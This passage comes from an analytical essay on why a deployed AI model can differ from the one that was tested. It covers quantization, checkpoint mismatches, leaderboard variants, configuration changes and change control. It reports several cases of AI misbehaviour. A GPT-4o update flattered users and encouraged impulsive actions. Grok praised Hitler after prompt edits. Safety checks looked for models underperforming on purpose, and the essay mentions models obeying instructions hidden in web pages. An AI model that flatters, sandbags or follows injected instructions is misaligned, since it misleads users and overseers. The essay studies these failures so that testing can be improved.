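A provider can also reduce precision without changing the weights. While a model writes, the server keeps intermediate results for the text so far in a cache, which it can store with fewer bits. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of 320 harmful prompts with a full-precision cache, 73.1% with a 4-bit cache and 13.4% with a 2-bit cache. Two bits is an extreme setting, but a hash of the weights would be the same in all three cases. Users may not notice less drastic changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that text classifiers did no better than chance at telling the output of 8-bit copies from the original's.

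### Faulty machines

None of the cases so far clearly involves a single machine that differs from others of its type, but such machines do exist. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI engineers investigated crashes in software that ChatGPT uses to search for data. They first treated the crashes as one problem and made no progress until they analysed every crash record from the previous year. One type of crash occurred in many clusters and regions. The other came from one region and had a clear start date, and the engineers traced it to a single physical computer whose processor miscalculated. Those crashes stopped once they removed the computer from service, although several weeks of stress tests on it had never reproduced the error.

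A bug in a standard software library caused the widespread crashes. The bug was more than 18 years old and was in every copy of the affected version, but it became a practical problem only after OpenAI changed other code and increased the load.

Bronson's faulty computer is the closest parallel to a badly cast suspension knuckle, whether it left the factory that way or deteriorated later. But it belonged to a search system and did not run the model itself. Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware produces wrong results without warning. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Google, Meta and Alibaba have all observed it at scale, and it caused 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions during the training of Meta's Llama 3. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists ageing circuits and hidden defects in the silicon among the causes. This evidence comes largely from training and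 general computing, so it does not show how often a faulty chip alters the answers users receive.

### Master or copy

To a customer, Anthropic's faults look like manufacturing variation. Two people could request Sonnet 4 in the same hour and get answers of different quality, and because of sticky routing, one of them could keep getting worse answers, like the owner of a bad car. The American legal definition of a manufacturing defect also seems to fit, since a misrouted request departed from what Anthropic intended. But almost every software bug departs from what its designers intended, so on that reading software would have hardly any design defects.

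Manufacturing variation can have a definite starting point, unlike random scatter. The casting sand in the Jeep engines had a start date, an end date and a specific cause, and it was still manufacturing variation. This weakens the objection that each fault came from a discrete change or misconfiguration, which Anthropic could reverse or correct to end the fault.

A better test is whether a correct copy of the same master would have the same fault. An engine built to the same drawings and properly cleaned contains no sand, so the sand was a fault in the copies. For an AI model, engineers can load the same weights, software and settings on another sound machine of the same type and send it similar requests. If the fault returns, it is in the master; otherwise, it was probably in the first machine.

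The master must include the serving software and settings as well as the weights. If the master is only the weights, every serving fault counts as a bad copy, and the test can't distinguish a broken chip from a wrong setting on a thousand servers. Developers also never test weights alone, because a model produces results only when a serving stack runs it.

| Case | Where the fault or difference lies | Term in the sum |
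|---|---|---|
| Slag in a Ford knuckle | One casting | Unit deviation (U) |
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | The routing rule | Configuration shift (C) |
| Stray tokens on TPU servers | A setting on a group of servers | Configuration shift (C) |
| Wrong top-k results | Sampling code and compiler | Configuration shift (C) |
| Changed refusals in a 4-bit copy | The rounded weight file | Design shift (D) |
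| Different answers at temperature 0 | Batch size at that moment | Mostly noise (N) |
| Bronson's faulty computer | One processor | Unit deviation (U) |

By this test, all three of Anthropic's faults were in the master, even though they reached only some users. A fleet built with the same routing rule would also misdirect requests, and any TPU server with the same setting could produce stray tokens. OpenAI's older machines are harder to classify. If all machines of that type gave slightly worse results, the difference was a configuration shift, but if the machines had deteriorated with age, new ones of the same type would have been fine. OpenAI did not say which explanation was correct.

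Intermittent faults make the test difficult to carry out. Anthropic's top-k bug appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding code, and Bronson's colleagues could not reproduce the error even on the faulty computer. In such cases engineers have to compare many machines to see where the fault occurs. A fault in one copy affects only one machine, while a fault in the master appears across machines that share a software version, a setting or a type of hardware.

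A fault in a single chip during training can affect every copy of the finished model. According to *LLM-PRISM*, training can continue after a silent error, which then changes how the rest of the training goes. The effect ends up in the master weights, and every later copy reproduces it exactly, so all the hashes match.

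## Changes to the model between testing and release

Exact copying does not help if the developer tested a different version from the one people use. Under the third premise, this mismatch comes from either a late design change or the configuration. Late design changes are mostly changes to the weights, and developers have practical reasons to keep making them.

### Why testing starts before training ends

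Pre-training on a vast amount of text produces a base model, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training starts from this base model. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes three post-training steps for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta first trained the model on example answers. It then rewarded the model for good answers to prompts, repeatedly removing the easy prompts. Finally, it trained the model on pairs of answers in which one was better. Meta kept this last step light and used it for "corner cases related to model response quality".

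Corrections like these cost far less than pre-training, so a developer can keep making them until shortly before release. Testing can also prompt new ones. Meta feeds data from its safety tests back into post-training, so a test that exposes a problem can lead to a new checkpoint that nobody has tested. If a developer repeated every test after every fix, it could not release the model until it had completed a full round of tests without finding anything to change.

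Some tests are also slow. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test in hours, but a serious test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs people to find the prompts and tools that bring out the model's best performance, try to get around its refusals, and grade long answers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote an invented model report as an example of good practice, in which six researchers spend eight weeks drawing out the model's abilities. They also note that teams often run and review such tests under intense time pressure.

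Suppose the tests take eight weeks and post-training ends one week before the planned launch. Testing the final weights would delay the launch by seven weeks. To launch on time, the developer has to start testing a checkpoint seven weeks before post-training ends. A sensible compromise is to run the slow tests on an early checkpoint and the quick ones on the final version, but then the report combines results from different models.

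### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024 with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. Readers noticed that o1 did worse than its preview version on some of these tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained on social media that OpenAI had run its preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well. The blogger Zvi collected these posts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He asked OpenAI which results described the released model and had no substantive answer after two days. OpenAI's position was that the results from the near-final checkpoint also applied to the release.

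This is a design shift in the weights, which Roon, a company employee, confirmed. Its size is unknown because Roon's posts give no figures, but they describe the released o1 as better than the preview "in every meaningful way". Customers would welcome that difference, but it is a problem for anyone relying on the tests to show that o1 lacked a dangerous ability, because the released model could do more than the tested one.

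### Two versions of o3

ARC Prize is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for models. OpenAI invited it to test o3, the successor to o1, before release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a score of 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles. For each puzzle, the model produced six samples at an estimated cost of $26. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, at $4,560, it scored 87.5%.

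OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize then gave the released model the same kind of test, and it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard. The medium score counts seven missing answers as wrong, but it would have reached only 60% if all seven had been correct.

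ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several differences between the preview and released versions of o3. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less computing power available for each question. Unlike the preview, it could handle images. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. It did not train the released model directly on ARC-AGI, although that model's training data probably included some of the puzzles from public sources.

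The drop from 75.7% to 53% combines the design shift D and the configuration shift C from the sum in the first section. The December results give some idea of how much computing power matters, since the same preview model gained about 12 points from more samples. But nobody ran the released weights with the preview's computing power, so the 23-point drop cannot be divided between the two causes. The case fits the third premise, which allows for either cause, and shows that an outsider may not be able to tell which one is responsible.

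The December headline would have led readers to expect too much of the released o3, and the o1 system card would have led them to expect too little of o1. A developer therefore can't assume that further post-training always adds ability, or that an earlier test always errs on the side of caution by overestimating it.

### The version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses a statistical model to turn the votes into ratings, and a model's expected win rate against another depends only on the gap between their ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a model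 with a 38-point lead should win about 55% of them.

The score put Maverick second. In its announcement, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes LMArena's response that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which Maverick tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. With an adjustment for style, the customised version ranked fifth. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder points out that ratings on the site are often close together. A fall of 30 places therefore exaggerates the difference in quality.

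Users also reported that Maverick's quality varied from one service to another. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed this to services that had not finished setting the model up, and he denied that Meta had trained it on test questions. He may well be right about the services, since a faulty setup can make a good model perform worse. But his explanation does not account for the leaderboard result, because the ranked and released versions differed by design.

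The word "late" in the third premise doesn't fit this case well. Meta had tuned the ranked version for a different purpose, and as far as anyone outside Meta can tell, it was a parallel variant of the released version rather than an early draft of it. This doesn't affect the sum, because D is the gap between the tested design and the released one, whichever came first.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta also tested 27 private variants on LMArena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. LMArena let a few companies test several variants privately without requiring them to publish every result, and it did not guarantee that a listed model matched the one customers could use. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but LMArena's own statement about Maverick supports their point that the listed and released versions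 can differ.

Picking the highest score from private tests inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The intervals were about 20 points either way, so measurement noise alone would explain the gap. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points above their true rating on average, because the highest of 27 random draws tends to be about two standard deviations above the mean. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. When variants differ in quality, a company that picks the highest score benefits from those differences as well as from luck.

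Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not show that Meta had listed the best one. Their results still show why a tester should know how many versions a developer tried. A developer that picks its best-scoring variant does the opposite of what the vehicle treaty's worst-case rule requires, and its score then overstates what the other variants can do.

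### An update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version.

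The model had changed under the same name before. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reports from OpenAI's account that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. For each update, the company post-trains a model again, starting from a pre-trained base. A test of GPT-4o from its launch would therefore describe weights that ChatGPT users no longer received.

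The DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* explains that OpenAI's pre-release offline evaluations of this update did not catch the problem. Human testers were told to focus on tone and style, and their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users responded well in A/B tests, where some users get the new version and others the old one, and OpenAI released the update.

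Anyone relying on old test results for GPT-4o had results for an earlier design. OpenAI had a different problem, because it tested the right version but measured the wrong things. User approval was a particularly poor safeguard because flattery tends to please people, at least at first.

The withdrawal was much easier than a car recall. Ford had to make and fit new knuckles, while OpenAI only had to send requests back to weights it still held. Because weights can be copied exactly, the restored weights are identical to the old ones, and earlier tests of them apply again if the configuration has not changed.

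### What a test report should disclose

Each of these cases became public because a preview beat its successor, someone ran a second test, users became suspicious or the public protested, so they do not show how often versions differ. Outsiders can rarely check, since Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine providers published enough information to confirm that the model they serve is the one they evaluated.

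McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere. It addresses the quality of the reports, not of the tests themselves. To meet its minimum requirement on model versions, a developer must name the versions it tested, label any identical to the deployed one, and state whether each had the full set of safeguards. The developer must also make clear which version produced each result.

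A developer that tested only earlier or alternative versions of a model can still get full credit if it estimates how their capabilities differ from those of the deployed model. The standard sets no method because McCaslin and colleagues know of no well-established one. A developer might run both versions on a test that neither has mastered, or describe the extra training and its likely effects. The estimate can be a short description in words.

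The requirement would have helped readers of the o1 card, who learned about the earlier checkpoint from social media. But a sentence like "we expect the differences to be small" might earn full credit while giving readers nothing to check. The standard is therefore better at revealing a mismatch than at measuring it. Measuring it requires a planned comparison of the two versions, which is the purpose of a bridging study.

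STREAM also covers differences that developers introduce deliberately. They often test a version without safeguards to learn what a user who defeated the safeguards could get from the model. This version doesn't always score higher on dangerous tasks. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version of o1 with safeguards did better. Training a model to comply with every request may damage its abilities. A developer can't assume that the version without safeguards is the more dangerous one, so the standard recommends testing both.

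By 2026 at least some cards gave details of this kind. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's February 2026 card for that model. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests to check whether the model was underperforming on purpose or refusing to answer. The transcripts came from a mixture of models, including two partly trained snapshots and the final one. Anthropic was still testing for danger during training, as OpenAI had with o1, but it disclosed this in the card and tested the final snapshot too.

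A developer can also test several snapshots as a precaution and report the highest score that any of them reached on a dangerous task, which is more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. This is close to the vehicle treaty's rule of choosing the worst case. The same practice is misleading on a leaderboard, where a high score advertises the model. The highest score still does not describe the final snapshot, so readers need the final snapshot's score as well.

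### When an earlier checkpoint is enough

OpenAI argued that the earlier o1 results applied to the release because the later post-training was incremental and the base model had not changed. This argument has some merit, since a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, and a few more weeks of training in following instructions are unlikely to teach it much virology.

In a separate defence, Roon said that the preparedness tests serve mainly to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to measure its abilities exactly. If a checkpoint falls far short of the dangerous level, a somewhat better model should fall short too, so the developer need not test again. Anthropic's first safety policy used a buffer of this kind, and Google DeepMind has described its approach similarly.

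The defence can be written as a condition. Let S be the checkpoint's score and L the level at which the developer would treat the capability as dangerous. Results from the checkpoint are enough if

S + G + E + M < L

G is the most that later post-training could add to the score. E is how much more a determined user could get out of the model than the testers did, and M allows for measurement error. Suppose L is 60%, G is 10 points, E is 10 and M is 5. A checkpoint that scores 30% passes, because the total is 55%. A checkpoint that scores 40% fails, because the total is 65%, and the developer has to test the final weights.

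Post-training may add little knowledge and still change a score a lot, because a model that knows how to do a task can fail it by misreading the instructions or misusing its tools. Zvi reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried a version of o1 on a set of tasks and estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious in this way. Suppose a checkpoint succeeds at 20% of tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious. If better instruction following turns half of the spurious failures into successes, the score rises to 48% with the same base model. The o1 checkpoint was known to follow instructions poorly, so this was the kind of improvement to worry about.

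Setting E to zero also treats a lower bound on risk as an upper bound without evidence. In the o1 card, OpenAI described its preparedness results as a lower bound on the potential risks, since better prompting or further training might bring out more. But as Zvi objected, a developer needs an upper bound to show that a model is below a dangerous level.

The argument from an unchanged base model is weaker still for behaviour that post-training creates, such as refusals. Kaya's experiments, described earlier, changed how often small models complied with harmful requests just by rounding their weights, and one update made GPT-4o more flattering. A shared base model is hardly evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests or does not flatter its users, because a base model has not yet been taught to do either.

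The margin also has to actually be large. OpenAI rated o1 "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and "low" for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. Its rules at the time let it release a model rated medium or below once safeguards were in place. The next rating up in either medium category would have blocked the release. Readers can't tell from the label alone whether the checkpoint was far below that boundary or just under it.

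For the same reason, a developer has to state L and its allowances before it sees the score. Otherwise it can look at a result of 50%, decide that the dangerous level is 70% and call the gap large enough. STREAM also says a developer should report which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, including whether it registered those conditions in advance. A developer could also build a record for G by running the same tests on the near-final checkpoint and the released version of each model. If post-training had once added 15 points, an allowance of 5 would be hard to defend.

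Anthropic has used a different comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. If the stronger model is acceptable, a weaker one should be too, and small changes during post-training matter less. This reasoning holds only if the developer tested the stronger model well and offers both on similar terms. A developer that restricted the stronger model to a few trusted customers could not infer that a slightly weaker one was safe for everyone. A weaker model may also refuse fewer harmful requests, which a capability ranking would not show.

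A margin is most useful for slow tests of capability, and the argument from the base model is also strongest for them. A developer can automate many tests of refusals and flattery and run them on the final weights in hours, so time pressure is a poor reason to rely on an earlier checkpoint for those behaviours.

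## Changes to the configuration around an unchanged model

Even when a developer tests its final weights, it tests them in one deployment configuration. Anyone who controls the configuration can later change how the model behaves without altering the weights. This is the other cause in the third premise, and several companies have described cases of it in detail.

### Three changes to Claude Code

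Claude Code is a harness that lets a Claude model edit files and run commands. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that the tool had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in the company's products. Customers who used the same models through the company's programming interface (API) were not affected.

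On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had waited so long for answers that the screen seemed to have frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April after users objected.

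On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to save time for people returning to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it clear the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. That reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can refer to it when it makes the next edit. As the session went on, Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

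The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and staff use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that users had left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100 words, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

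Anthropic did not publish a margin of error for the 3% or the number of evaluations in the broader set. If it ran 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm was 64%. A drop in both models makes a fluke less likely. Small drops are also hard to detect. By the same calculation as for the misrouted requests, a tester would need about 2,900 attempts with the line and 2,900 without it to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%. More attempts would not help if the line harmed only kinds of task that the tests left out.

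The tests also did not always use the product that customers had. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) lists staff using different builds as one reason the company missed the faults, and Anthropic has promised that more employees will use the exact public build. Anthropic also added the prompt line on the same day it released Opus 4.7. People who switched to the new model that day got new weights and a new configuration together, so they could not tell from experience which one had caused any change.

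Complaints are weak evidence that a configuration has changed. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena. When people compared the same pairs of unchanged models, the share who voted that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because users had become harder to please. This fits Anthropic's account that the first reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Records of what the tool did are better evidence. InfoQ reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had started to do less research before editing code. Her findings broadly matched the causes Anthropic identified, although its account did not confirm all of her findings.

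### Instructions added to Grok

Some changes to a system prompt have much larger effects. People on the social network X can get a reply from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, by including "@grok" in a post. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) counts three incidents in 2025 in which the bot ran with altered system prompts.

In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*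 reprints xAI's explanation that someone had bypassed its review process and added an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot added old instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company experimented with the added text and identified three lines as the cause. They told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. When users posted extremist views, Grok repeated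 and reinforced them.

*Groks instructies*, a copy of xAI's full statement, also describes the company's normal tests. xAI tests a new model by itself, then again with the bot's system prompt and tools. This is sensible because testing the weights alone could not have shown the effect of the added lines. The statement does not explain why the tests missed that effect. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Rosen, Lankford and other members of the US Congress (2025) asked whether xAI had followed a different process for an update on 4 July and whether there had been warning signs.

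Others in Congress doubted that the prompt was the whole cause. Jewish Insider quotes a letter in which House members asked why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected the training data and the weights. xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, replied that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that the fault was confined to the bot's "integration layer on X". xAI also said that other services using its models were unaffected. That comparison helps separate a fault in the model from one in its configuration, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. The timing also fits xAI's account. However, Musk had announced a "significantly" improved Grok on 4 July, so another change may have contributed.

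Both sides could be right. The instructions did not tell Grok to praise Hitler, and another model given the same lines might have refused. xAI's experiments changed the lines but used the same model, so they could show which lines mattered for Grok, but not whether Grok was unusually easy to push in that direction. Testing that would require giving the same prompt to several different models. A prompt that is harmless with one model may cause harm with its successor.

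### Two harnesses on one day

ARC Prize measured the effect of a harness directly in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3, its latest test, is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize published both scores on the day the model launched. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it.

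The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so the full results give a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

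The effect of one setting can depend on another. Raising the effort from low to max added about 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one point with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores with the adapter were already near 100% and had little room to rise.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official harness, and 38.3% once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it uses in its own products. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, much as Claude Code's bug did by accident. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

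OpenAI recommends testing with its own settings because they match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but the argument is sound for those two products. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and now publishes both results. A business that builds its own product on Astra could get performance closer to either result, depending on whether it turns the settings on.

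Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, still a very large improvement.

Companies other than the developer can also build harnesses. The Next Web reports that, with a harness from Nvidia, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level. Strands Agents makes a similar claim about its own software and the same model in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, but it is advertising its product.

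The worked example of relying on an earlier checkpoint included a safety margin of 10 points for what a determined user could add to the testers' result. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and at least 36 for Astra. The gain may be smaller on tests of dangerous knowledge, where remembering earlier moves matters less. But a developer that tests with a basic harness needs evidence before assuming that a better one would add only 10 points.

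### Who makes the change

The cases so far involve different people with control over different parts of the configuration.

| Who makes the change | What they can usually change | Who gets the changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, default settings, filters and routing in its own products | Everyone who uses the product |
| Hosting company | Filters, number format and the date a version is withdrawn | Its customers for that model |
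| Business customer | Prompts, tools and harness in its own product | Its staff or customers |
| User | Effort, personal instructions and connected tools | Mostly that user |

A hosting company runs other companies' models on its own computers and sells access to them. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's own programming interface lacks, so the same model can behave differently depending on where a customer buys it. They also found that, of two hosts running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Together AI publishes the number format it uses and Groq does not. A host can also introduce serving faults like those at Anthropic in 2025.

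A company can have more than one of these roles. xAI trained Grok, ran the bot and owned the network on which it posted. Responsibility can also be shared. Anthropic set Claude Code's default effort to medium, and users could change it. But most people keep defaults, so the company that sets them largely decides what people get. InfoQ describes one user who did change the configuration, by writing a script that ran before Claude made certain tool calls. It was meant to counter instructions in Anthropic's prompt that the user blamed for careless work.

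Often only the person who makes a change knows that old test results may no longer apply. A developer may not know when a business customer has rewritten its prompt, and a customer may not know when a host has changed a filter. Harm from a change can also take time to appear. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with Claude Code notices bad answers and corrects them, whereas in an automated process a mistake may show up only several tasks later.

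### When a customer adds untested tools

The classification is hardest to apply when a customer connects a model to tools that the developer never tested it with. For example, a developer might test a model with web search and a program for running code, and a pharmacy chain might then connect the model to its stock records and let it order medicines from suppliers.

Connecting the tool is a design change to the chain's own assistant, because every pharmacist who uses the assistant gets the new ability. The model's design has not changed, since its weights are the same and other customers' results are unaffected. The connection could also be called ordinary use, because the developer sells an interface for connecting tools and the chain is using it as intended.

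ARC Prize's tests support treating the combination of a model and its tools as a new product. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of guards in the game. ARC Prize says these results describe the model and its tools together and should not be compared directly with those of human players, who had no such tools.

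The best answer depends on which test result someone wants to reuse. If the developer measured how much the model knows about drug interactions, the result still applies, because the ordering system does not reduce that knowledge. But if the developer measured how often the model takes harmful actions, and the model could not order anything during the test, the result provides little evidence about ordering medicines. For that purpose, the chain has a new, untested product.

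The chain should therefore test the assistant, because the chain chose the tool and knows what a wrong order would cost. The developer could not test every combination in advance, since twenty tools, each either connected or not, give 1,048,576 combinations before anyone varies the prompt. However, the developer is better placed to test general tendencies, such as whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a web page, and only the developer can correct them by retraining a closed model. The developer also needs to tell customers which kinds of tool it tested.

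One objection is that this division gives a developer a reason to test very little, since the customer is responsible for everything else. A small pharmacy can't run thousands of trials either. Holding the developer responsible for the kinds of tool it advertises would remove much of that incentive, while the customer would still be responsible for the particular tool and the permissions it grants. The chain could also limit the risk without a large test, for example by requiring a pharmacist to approve each order. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to disclose changes in tool access, but they note that the European Union's guidance on substantial modifications mainly concerns fine-tuning.

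Even a developer's own tools can make a model behave unexpectedly. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of two faults in Grok 4. When people asked the model for its surname, it searched the web, where it could find the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI responded by changing the prompts. A search tool's results can change as the web changes, so a test of a model with web search can go out of date even if nobody alters the configuration.

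### Settings on physical products

Physical products also have settings and accessories that users can change. A driver can fit different tyres or tow a trailer, and a nurse can set the alarm limits on a heart monitor. Manufacturers can often manage these changes because they know which direction makes things worse. A heavier trailer makes a car harder to stop, so a carmaker can test a heavy one and tell drivers not to exceed that weight.

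The vehicle treaty's rule of testing the worst case is difficult to apply to AI configurations. A system prompt can contain any text, and no scale ranks prompts from safest to most dangerous. Reasoning effort does have a scale, but unlike with trailer weight, the worst case is not always at one end. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort, so a tester who tried only the lowest and highest settings would have missed the worst result.

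AI configurations also change faster. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April to version 2.1.116 on 20 April. None of the faults in Claude Code or Grok lasted as long as the three months that the vehicle treaty gives a manufacturer to correct its cars.

The other difference is that one operator can change every user's product at once. A driver who fits bad tyres changes one car, and a factory worker who ignores a procedure can usually spoil only that factory's parts. In May 2025, an unapproved edit to Grok's prompt changed the bot for everyone on X. Some physical products can now be changed this way too. The day after the July incident, Musk said that a new version of Grok would reach Tesla cars within a week.

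After the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. A gradual release exposes fewer people to a bad change, but while it is under way, people using the same product have different configurations. Such differences were part of Anthropic's difficulty in March and April, when each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule and the combined complaints looked like a general decline.

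## Change control: which changes need new approval

After the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic promised to evaluate every change to the system prompt. Most organisations can't repeat all their tests after every change, so they need a way to decide which changes require new evidence and who has to approve them. Aircraft, drug and medical device makers use change control for this.

### How the procedure works

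Suppose a company sells a heart monitor and wants to change the code that controls when the alarm sounds. The details vary by industry, but the company would go through roughly six steps.

1. It freezes a baseline by storing the approved version with its specification, test cases and test results.
2. It describes the change and the reason for it.
3. It classifies the change as minor, so that the company can approve it internally, or major, so that the regulator has to approve it.
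4. It gathers evidence that the new alarm code works and that the rest of the monitor still does.
5. Someone other than the engineer who wrote the code approves or rejects the change.
6. It records the decision, updates the specification and manuals, and gives the new version its own identifier.

Most of the savings come from the third step, because a minor change needs less testing and the company doesn't have to wait for a regulator. The company therefore has to classify the change before it has much evidence about the change's effects.

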